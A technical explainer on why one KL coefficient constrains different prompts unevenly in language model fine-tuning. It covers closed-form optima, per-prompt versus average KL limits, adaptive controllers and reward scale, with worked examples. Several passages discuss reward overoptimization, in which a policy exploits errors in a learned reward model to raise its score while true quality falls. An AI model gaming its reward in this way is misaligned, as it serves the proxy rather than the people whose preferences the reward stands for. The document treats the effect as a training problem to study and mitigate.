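# How a Single KL Coefficient Regularizes Prompts Unevenly in Language Model Training

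## The KL penalty and its coefficient

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference model. Developers use it late in training, when the model already writes fluent text and they are training it on a reward or on human preferences. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL coefficient, or beta, sets the weight of the penalty, and in the standard objective it is the same for every prompt.

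### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a given prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy. Here "policy" always means the model in training, written `π(y|x)`. The reference model, `π_ref`, stays frozen. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward `r(x,y)` is a number that scores a response. The reward may come from a program that checks a final answer, or from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer.

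The KL divergence on one prompt is the average log ratio of policy to reference probability, taken over the policy's own responses:

`KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]`

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The log ratios are ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for A, −1.10 for B and +1.39 for C. The KL divergence is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is −0.16 − 0.11 + 1.11 = 0.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always answered C would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, compared with only 0.69 for one that always answered A, because the reference model gives A a higher probability.

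Lambert explains in *Regularization* that this direction of the divergence heavily penalizes a policy that places much probability where the reference model had little. Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute the sum, so trainers estimate it from rollouts.

### The objective and its optimum

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large pretrained language models, following earlier work on dialogue and other sequence models. The objective has kept its form since. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write it as an average over prompts of expected reward minus beta times KL:

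`maximize  E_x [ E_{y~π} r(x,y) − beta · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]`

Beta, measured in units of reward per nat, is the amount the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence. At beta = 0.1, a policy change that adds one nat of divergence on a prompt improves the objective for that prompt only if it raises the expected reward there by more than 0.1.

If the policy can be any distribution at all on each prompt, the average splits into separate problems, one per prompt, and each has an exact solution. Fix x and require the probabilities to sum to 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to `π(y|x)` to zero gives

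`r(x,y) − beta · ( ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0`

so the log probability of each response equals its log probability under the reference model, plus r/beta, plus a constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation in this form. Exponentiating yields the optimal policy:

`π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / beta ) / Z(x)`

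Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula another way, which also shows how much using a different policy lowers the objective. On each prompt the objective equals `beta · ln Z(x) − beta · KL(π ‖ π*)`, and the second term is zero only when the policy is exactly `π*`.

In the three-response example, suppose C gets a reward of 1 and A and B get 0. At beta = 1, the exponential multiplies C's weight by 2.72, and after normalization C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, with a KL of 0.11 nats. This policy scores about 0.30 on the objective. The reference model scores 0.20, and a policy that always answered C would score lower than both, at 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. At beta = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so C takes more than 99.9 percent of the probability and the KL reaches 1.61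 nats. At both values of beta, A and B keep their ratio of five to three because they get the same reward.

In this formula, only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the change in Z(x) cancels it. A response that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The formula is an idealization, because a real policy is one network whose parameters serve all prompts, and it stops training after a finite number of steps.

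### Reasons for the penalty

The main reason for the KL penalty is that learned rewards are reliable only near the data used to train them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the policy against the reward model. Most of the ranked responses came from models that had only imitated human demonstrations. A policy that drifts far from those models writes text of a kind that the contractors rarely or never ranked, so the reward model must extrapolate to score it. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty, with the demonstration-trained model as reference, to limit the damage from unreliable scores.

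That damage is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The same paper describes a synthetic experiment from 2023 in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so the experimenters could measure both rewards. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. In extreme cases the problem is visible in the model's output, and Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters as examples.

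A second reason for the KL penalty is to keep the model's text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and they asked people to judge only the style. The reward didn't measure whether a continuation made sense or stayed on topic, so they relied on the KL term for both. Forgetting is a related concern. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model's loss of older skills closely tracked its KL divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96). However, they measured that divergence only on prompts from the new task, and in the opposite direction from the usual penalty.

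The case that a KL penalty preserves diversity is more mixed. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective stops a policy from settling on one high-reward answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a mostly theoretical paper, finds that diversity keeps declining without a KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, provided the base model is reasonably capable. But a penalty with a small coefficient may protect very little. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports toy experiments with bigram models, which predict each token from the previous one alone. After training with beta = 0.02 across eight random base models, 99.6 percent of outputs were valid, but the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, had fallen almost to zero. Training ended there even though bigram policies much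 closer to the target distribution existed.

In his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed beta or, in many recipes for reasoning and tool use, no KL term. The recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models leave it out. The main reason for the penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers, because such a program is harder to exploit than a reward model. When Lambert's group trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on beta = 0.

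### Where beta enters in PPO, GRPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that both Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used. In each round, the policy produces rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected. A value function, another network trained alongside the policy, estimates the expected result. PPO also clips each update, but this only limits the distance from the previous round's policy, so the policy can still move far over many rounds. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model by subtracting beta times each token's log ratio from the reward at that token. The reward model's score usually arrives at the last token. The deductions sum to beta times the response's log ratio, and the average of this sum over a prompt's rollouts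 is beta times the per-prompt KL.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of rollouts for each question, and each rollout gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the rollout shares it. If one of four rollouts is correct, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO leaves the KL term out of the advantage and adds it directly to the loss, multiplied by beta, so the term is not divided by the standard deviation. The DeepSeekMath run used beta = 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's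 score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss changes what the policy learns. Shah and colleagues show that the usual GRPO version, which has the penalty in the loss, gives a biased gradient. Training therefore does not exactly optimize the objective above, and the closed-form optimum is only an approximate guide to where a GRPO run will end up. When they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the unbiased version, with the penalty in the reward, did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

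**DPO.** Direct Preference Optimization needs neither rollouts during training nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form optimum around and solved it for the reward:

`r(x,y) = beta · ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + beta · ln Z(x)`

In other words, any policy is optimal for some reward, and one can read that reward off the log ratios. The first term, with the current policy in place of `π*`, is the implicit reward. The standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences holds that one response beats another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ is the logistic function. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that a trainer can compute from a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

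`loss = −ln σ( beta · ln[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − beta · ln[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )`

In DPO, beta sets how far the log ratios must move to express a given preference, and there is no separate KL penalty to switch off. For the policy to imply that y_w wins 90 percent of the time, the beta-scaled difference inside σ must reach ln 9, or about 2.2. At beta = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the two log ratios must differ by about 22 nats. At beta = 0.5, which they used for summarizing forum posts, they must differ by about 4.4 nats.

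### One coefficient, many prompts

Researchers usually report the resulting deviation as an average. Rafailov and colleagues compared training methods by plotting reward against KL averaged over a set of test prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that adjusted beta during training, and targeted an average KL of 6 nats on descriptive writing and 10 on cheerful writing. An average of 6 nats can result from 6 nats on every prompt, or from 1 nat on nine prompts out of ten and 51 nats on the tenth.

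Some evidence suggests that the same coefficient can act very differently on different tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares six values of beta on a model with half a billion parameters. At beta = 0.3, on the PantryPlan task, the policy had a diversity score of 0.93, close to its initial 0.91, and solved 82.5 percent of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, a mathematical task, the policy solved 20.7 percent within eight attempts at the same beta, while a method that replays verified solutions solved 81.6 percent.

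The closed-form optimum gives a reason to expect this within a single run as well. The rewards and reference probabilities in it change from prompt to prompt and only beta stays fixed, so the same beta may have different effects on different prompts.

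## Why an equal coefficient does not mean equal deviation

In the closed-form optimum, beta is the only quantity that prompts share. Even a prompt's frequency in training has no effect, because it scales the reward and the penalty equally.

Let `G_x(k)` be the largest gain in expected reward over the reference model that any policy can reach on prompt x with k nats of KL. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because the cheapest improvements come first. The problem on each prompt is then

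`maximize over k:  G_x(k) − beta · k`

and the best k lies where the slope of the curve has fallen to beta. At the optimum, therefore, a little more KL would raise the reward at the same rate on every prompt. The slope may reach beta after a tenth of a nat on one prompt and after ten nats on another. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, its curve is flat and its KL is zero at any positive beta.

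### A limit on the average and a limit on every prompt

Beta is also the Lagrange multiplier of a limit on KL. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, start from the limit and put it on the average over prompts:

`maximize  E_x E_{y~π} r(x,y)   subject to   E_x [ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ] ≤ K`

Penalizing KL divergence with a coefficient beta has the same solutions as limiting it to at most K. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this from strong duality, which holds because the problem is convex and the reference model is strictly below the limit. The problem has only one limit, so it has only one beta, which is higher when K is lower.

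Limiting the KL on every prompt is a different problem, because each prompt needs its own multiplier, beta(x). In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) require the KL on a given prompt to stay below a fixed number. Their solution has the familiar exponential form, with the strength of the exponential set to bring that prompt's KL up to the limit. The multiplier can also be zero. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which applies a safety limit at every state of a control problem, gives the general condition that at a given state either the limit binds or its multiplier is zero. In the earlier three-response example, a policy that always answers C has a KL of 1.61 nats. A limit of 2 nats would never bind there, so beta(x) would be zero and the policy would always answer C.

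The literature doesn't always distinguish the two problems. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) state the limit for every prompt but write the solution using a single multiplier with no prompt index. Their experiments use one coefficient on a divergence averaged over prompts.

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced this choice before it arose in language model training. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits how far each update can move a policy. Its theory requires a KL bound at every state, but the paper describes this as impractical because there are too many constraints, and bounds the average instead. The two approaches performed similarly in its experiments. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) likewise constrains a policy's average entropy, using one temperature as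 the multiplier, and lets entropy vary between states. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) argues for adjusting entropy state by state in tasks that need precise control.

A limit on an average can be met even when some prompts exceed it, because others fall below it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They train language models under a limit on a learned harm score, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. If the responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and satisfies the limit, although the second response is unsafe. In one experiment they started from a model whose average already met the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. They then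 replaced every negative score with zero, so that safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. KL is never negative, so the offsetting is milder, but a very low KL on one prompt still leaves room for a very high KL on another.

A trainer can't store a separate multiplier for every possible prompt. One alternative is to predict each multiplier with a second network. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses such a network to set how strictly a learned policy must follow a human's at each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a single multiplier can't guarantee safety at particular states, but adds that the network's gradients distort the size of the multiplier updates.

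### The most reward for a given average KL

Maximizing reward with a single KL coefficient, beta, gives the highest average reward possible for the average KL that results. To see why, let π* maximize average reward minus beta times average KL. If another policy had higher average reward and no higher average KL, it would beat π* on this objective, which is impossible. This argument needs neither smoothness nor convexity, and it is much older than language models. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, an operations research paper, recommends multipliers for dividing limited resources among independent activities and calls them "fail-safe" because any solution they produce is a true one.

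An idealized case shows how uneven the best division can be. Suppose that on each prompt the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the reward scale. Multiplying a normal density by `exp(r/beta)` gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by `s²/beta`. The KL between two such distributions is the squared shift divided by `2s²`. It equals the KL between the policies themselves, because the ratio of their probabilities depends on a response only through its reward. Hence

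`KL = s² / (2 · beta²)      gain = s² / beta = s · √(2 · KL)`

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain on a prompt is beta times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and they recover the same formulas as a special case. The square root matches the early part of the overoptimization curve.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, a narrow one with s = 0.5 and a wide one with s = 2, and beta is 0.5. The table compares the resulting policy, whose KL averages 4.25 nats, with a policy whose KL is 4.25 nats on each prompt.

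| Prompt | KL at beta = 0.5 | Gain at beta = 0.5 | beta(x) that gives 4.25 nats | Gain at 4.25 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| Wide, s = 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 5.83 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.5 | | 7.29 |

The single coefficient raises reward by 8.5 in total, compared with about 7.3 when the KL is divided equally, but it makes the KL on the wide prompt sixteen times that on the narrow one. On the narrow prompt, the policy's average reward rises by one standard deviation, to a level that about one in six of the reference model's responses reaches. On the wide prompt, it rises by four standard deviations, to a level that about one in 32,000 reaches.

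Dividing the KL equally among prompts loses more reward when s varies more widely. If rewards are normally distributed, the equal division gives a fraction of the single-beta gain equal to the mean of s divided by its root mean square. This fraction is 86 percent in this example, but it would be 98 percent if half the prompts had s = 0.8 and half had s = 1.2.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss can be small in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each average KL for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful requests. They compared this estimate with the reward from best-of-N, which samples N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. When ties are rare, best-of-N has a KL of about ln N − (N − 1)/N nats on every prompt, whatever the reward scale, so it divides KL almost equally.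 Its reward was still close to the estimated best across the range of KL, which suggests that unequal division would have added little on these tasks. The comparison is weakest at high KL, because the estimate used 10,000 samples per prompt. This limits the estimate's KL on each prompt to ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, and all prompts approach that limit at low beta.

Equal allowances can also leave KL unused within a single response. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) caps a response's total KL from a model that poses little copyright risk. It finds that giving every token the same allowance is often too conservative, because tokens on which the models already agree leave most of theirs unused. It therefore carries the unused KL forward to later tokens.

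### When the argument fails

The argument for using the same KL coefficient on every prompt adds up rewards from different prompts, so a point of reward has to be equally valuable on each. Standard reward model training does not ensure this. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over prompts and responses together, which fixes the overall scale but lets the scale differ from prompt to prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that training on comparisons captures which response people prefer, but not by how much.

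Suppose the wide prompt is wide only because the reward model scores it on a scale four times as large. In the narrow prompt's units, the gains at beta = 0.5 are 0.5 for the narrow prompt and 2 for the wide one, or 2.5 in total. Dividing the same total KL equally between the two prompts would give a total gain of 2.9. Equal division now gives the larger gain, by the same ratio by which the single coefficient's gain was larger before.

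The rewards must also be equally reliable. Suppose that on the wide prompt the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the rest of the spread is normally distributed reward model error, independent of quality. The optimum at beta = 0.5 still has a KL of 8 nats, because it depends only on the spread of the measured reward. But the true gain is the variance of the true quality divided by beta, or 0.5, which the narrow prompt achieves with a KL of only 0.5 nats. A single coefficient therefore produces the most deviation on the prompts where the reward model's scores vary most, even where much of that variation is error.

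This is a mild kind of error, since the true reward never falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the loss from an imperfect reward in the general case and find that it depends on the exponential of the error divided by beta. The same error therefore does far more damage at a low beta, and a large error on one kind of prompt can do damage on those prompts while the average looks fine. Checking answers with a program makes the rewards more evenly reliable but not comparable, since a correct answer earns 1 whether the problem is trivial or important.

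Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that every nat is equally harmful. A policy that always opens with a greeting the reference model uses 37 percent of the time, and is otherwise unchanged, is about one nat from the reference model and probably harmless. A policy that moves 1 percent of its probability to responses the reference model gives once in a million has a KL of only 0.08 nats, although one response in a hundred is now of a kind users would almost never have seen before. If a faulty reward model scores those responses at 1,000, the expected reward rises by about 10, while the penalty at beta = 0.5 is 0.04.

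Zhang and colleagues describe a problem with heavy-tailed rewards, in which extreme scores are much more common than under a normal distribution. With such rewards, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward within any KL limit, however small. They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards they had stretched by raising each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the training reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, gave more stable results. The stretching was artificial, and Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that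 each unit of KL corresponds to the same amount of harm.

A single beta is therefore the efficient choice for the objective as written, but that objective depends on substantial assumptions about the reward. Limiting KL on every prompt gives up some measured reward in exchange for a bound that holds whether or not those assumptions are true, although a bound on KL does not limit harm.

### Controllers that adjust beta during training

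A trainer who wants a particular amount of KL can adjust beta until it appears. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL, which made them hard to compare. At each step t their controller compares the measured KL with a target and changes beta in proportion to the relative error:

`e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )`

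`beta_{t+1} = beta_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)`

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 6.6, the error is 0.1 and beta rises by 1 percent. At 9 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so beta rises by 2 percent, the maximum per step. At that rate beta doubles in 35 steps. The runs on writing style had about 1,950 batches, enough for beta to change by a large factor. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues kept beta fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for forum posts.

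The controller approximates the multiplier for a limit on average KL by raising the KL coefficient when KL is above the target and lowering it when KL is below. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models to adapt the length of their reasoning, similarly describes its controller as a dual update based on a moving average of KL.

An adaptive KL controller takes the average KL as input and outputs a single coefficient, so it can only raise or lower the KL on all prompts together. In the two-prompt example, a target average of 4.25 nats leads to beta = 0.5 and KLs of 0.5 and 8 nats. Halving the target raises beta to 0.71 and lowers the KLs to 0.25 and 4 nats. The ratio between them stays at sixteen to one for any target.

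Unlike a fixed beta, a controller also makes the KL on each prompt depend on the other prompts in the training mix. If the mix changes so that three-quarters of the prompts are wide, the controller must raise beta to 0.60 to hold the average KL at 4.25 nats. The KL on the narrow prompt then falls from 0.5 to 0.35 nats, even though the prompt itself hasn't changed.

Adaptive controllers can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports an ablation in which PPO used an adaptive controller with beta starting at 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training. The paper attributes the fall to a large deviation from the original policy, which made the KL term outweigh the reward.

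Adaptive controllers have since become less common. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its version in a rewrite, and that his group's Open Instruct code uses a static beta of 0.05. Some newer methods control the KL of each training update instead of the distance from the reference model. *LoGRA* (2026) predicts the KL that an update will cause and keeps it within a budget. With a budget of 0.00015 nats per update, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems averaged 71.0 percent late in training, compared with 70.3 percent without control and 63.4 percent with a budget ten times larger. With only two seeds per setting, the small advantage over no control could be noise. These budgets, too, apply to an update as a whole and don't fix the KL on any one prompt.

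### One network for all prompts

Everything so far has assumed an unrestricted policy. In a real network, a gradient step that improves the responses to one prompt changes parameters that also shape the responses to others. When training converges, the gradient of the objective is zero only in sum:

`Σ_x p(x) · ∇_θ [ E_{y~π} r(x,y) − beta · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ] = 0`

Here θ is the network's parameters and p(x) is the prompt's share of the training data. The terms for individual prompts can be far from zero as long as they cancel.

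An extreme version of the two-prompt example shows the effect. Suppose the network has one adjustable parameter, d, which raises the average reward by d standard deviations on both prompts. The KL is then `d²/2` on each prompt and the gain is `s · d`. At beta = 0.5 the best d is 2.5, so both prompts have a KL of about 3.1 nats, compared with 0.5 and 8 under the unrestricted policy. The total gain falls from 8.5 to 6.25. A little more KL would now add reward at different rates on the two prompts, 0.2 per nat on the narrow one and 0.8 on the wide one, and only the average of these rates equals beta.

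Prompt frequency now matters, although it canceled out of the unrestricted problem. If nine prompts in ten are narrow, the best d falls to 1.3 and the KL is 0.85 nats on both kinds, so the common prompts largely determine how far the policy moves on the uncommon ones. Real networks lie between this case and full independence, since they can respond differently to prompts they represent differently. When every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the unrestricted optimum is the reference model itself, but with sharing, training on other prompts can still move the policy on that prompt.

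Measurements confirm that trained policies fall short of the optimal policy, though they don't isolate the effect of sharing. Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward, the output of a classifier for positive reviews, and estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by `exp(r/beta)`. After two million training continuations, the amount in their main experiments, PPO earned clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL. More training closed most of the gap, so much of the gap came from stopping early.

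Monteiro Paes and colleagues found larger and more persistent shortfalls. They tuned PPO, GRPO and DPO extensively on a 1-billion-parameter summarization model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model, but all three methods stayed well below the estimated limit at every KL tested. They suggest that too few samples per prompt or poorly calibrated rewards may be responsible, but leave the question open. Interference between prompts could also contribute, but a curve of average reward against average KL can't show whether it does, because the same average shortfall could come from every prompt or from only a few.

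## How reward scale changes the deviation

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the closed-form optimum unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Multiplying every reward by c changes the optimum in the same way as dividing beta by c, because both turn `r/beta` into `c·r/beta`.

In the earlier three-response example, where C earns 1 and A and B earn 0, the KL at beta = 1 is 0.11 nats. It is still 0.11 if C earns 6 and A and B earn 5. If C earns 10 and A and B earn 0, it rises to 1.61, the same as with the original rewards at beta = 0.1.

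How fast KL grows with scale depends on how large the reward gaps are relative to beta. When the gaps are small, KL is approximately the variance of the reward divided by `2·beta²`, so doubling the scale quadruples the KL, as in the normal-reward example. When the gaps are large, KL levels off because the policy already gives the best responses almost all the probability. At beta = 1, raising C's reward from 0.5 to 1 increases the KL from 0.02 to 0.11 nats, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds only about 0.002 nats.

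### The sharpness factor

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call the ratio of reward gap to beta the sharpness factor. For a better response y₁ and a worse response y₂ to the same prompt, it is

`κ = [ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ] / beta`

and at the optimum it equals the change in the log odds of y₁ over y₂ from the reference model to the policy.

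The sharpness factor determines how far the odds shift, but the final odds also depend on the reference model's odds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, 2026) point out that the optimal policy can still favor the worse response if the reference model favored it strongly enough. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to give the worse response as the better one. With a sharpness factor of 3, the optimal policy is still five times as likely to give the worse response. With a factor of 10, it is more than 200 times as likely to give the better one. The same beta can therefore correct the reference model's mistake on a prompt with large reward gaps but not on one with small gaps.

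Jia and colleagues varied the factor across three runs, each training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The first run used a reward gap of 5 between correct and incorrect answers and beta = 0.001, for a factor of 5000. The second used a gap of 2 at the same beta, for a factor of 2000, and the third used a gap of 1 and beta = 0.005, for a factor of 200. They measured accuracy on validation problems every five steps, fitted a smooth curve to each run, and marked the point from which the curve stayed flat and close to its later best.

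Runs with a higher factor plateaued much earlier, with the 5000 run first and the 200 run last. They also had higher final accuracy.

The closed-form optimum can't explain these differences. Even a factor of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10⁸⁷, so in all three runs the optimal policy is almost always right on any problem that the reference model has a realistic chance of solving. The runs differed in the path that training took. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the factor describes the ideal target, not how fast an optimizer approaches it, and they don't claim that it alone caused the results. Each setting had one seed, and only comparing the first two runs isolates reward scale, since the third also changed beta.

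The runs are also only indirect evidence about differences between prompts, because each run used the same reward gap for every problem and the comparison measured accuracy, not KL. They only make it plausible that a prompt with larger rewards would train differently from the other prompts in the same run.

### Why scale differs between prompts

Learned reward models get their scale from agreement between people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of people prefer one response to another, the gap between the two rewards is

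`r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]`

A 60 percent majority gives a reward gap of 0.41, and a 99 percent majority gives a gap of 4.6. At any given beta, the optimal policy therefore shifts the log-odds about eleven times as far for the near-unanimous preference as for the narrow majority.

How strongly people agree that one reply is better is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled reply to the same reply with spelling mistakes, while people may split almost evenly over two pieces of medical advice whose differences matter much more. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) traces the problem to the Bradley-Terry assumption that the log odds of a preference grow in proportion to the reward gap, at the same rate for every pair. It proposes a separate scale for each pair when training the reward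 model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the usual practice to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, because some kinds of prompt are harder to judge than others. In a game with more luck, the better player wins less reliably, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller difference in rating.

Real reward models follow the formula only loosely. Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, so a reward model has to estimate agreement from how consistently people labeled similar pairs.

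At the other extreme, rewards on some prompts barely vary from one response to another. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined seven text generation datasets using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. It estimated the standard deviation of rewards on each prompt from ten sampled responses. In three of the datasets, this was near zero for a considerable number of prompts whose average reward was well below what was possible, meaning that the models' responses to them were all about equally poor.

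Training also mixes different kinds of reward. Rewards of 0 or 1 from a program can't have a standard deviation above 0.5 on any prompt, but scores from a learned reward model have no such limit. A single prompt can also receive more than one kind of reward. DAPO, a reinforcement learning recipe for reasoning models, adds a reward based on length to the reward for correctness, and Jia and colleagues note that the length reward is typically much smaller. When some rollouts on a prompt are right and others wrong, most of the standard deviation comes from the correctness reward. When every rollout is right, only the length reward varies, so the standard deviation is smaller.

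### Where the optimum lies and how fast training reaches it

Reward scale also affects how quickly the policy moves. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gradient of expected reward on one prompt:

`‖ ∇_θ E_{y~π} r(x,y) ‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)`

Here L is the length of the response, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The limit arises because each response contributes to the policy update in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. If the likely responses all have about the same reward, that difference is close to zero for them. An unlikely response may have a far higher reward, but its tiny probability keeps its contribution small.

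A prompt with a low reward standard deviation therefore always trains slowly, but its optimal policy can still be far from the reference model. Suppose one response in a million earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and beta is 0.05. The standard deviation under the reference model is 0.001, but the optimal policy produces that response 99.8 percent of the time and has a KL of 13.8 nats. Training would almost never sample the response, so in practice the policy would hardly move. If all rewards on the prompt are instead within 0.01 of each other, the optimal policy is close to the reference model, with a KL of at most 0.005 nats.

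Adam, the standard optimizer, doesn't correct for slow prompts. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a flat prompt's share of it stays as small as before. Razin, Zhou and colleagues used Adam, and reinforcement learning still had little effect on the rewards of these prompts. Raising the learning rate didn't help enough either. A short phase of supervised training on good responses worked better, because the model's responses then differed in reward. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 percent of the examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

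In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to the objective with a KL penalty. They prove that raising expected reward by a given amount takes time at least of the order of `V^(−1/3)`, where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Halving all rewards cuts V to a quarter, which raises this minimum by about 59 percent if nothing else changes.

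They tested the effect on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using several reward models normalized to a common scale. One ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the responses similar rewards, with a variance of 0.111. The others had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses. Training with the perfectly accurate model still raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. These results compare whole reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between prompts, as are the runs of Jia and colleagues.

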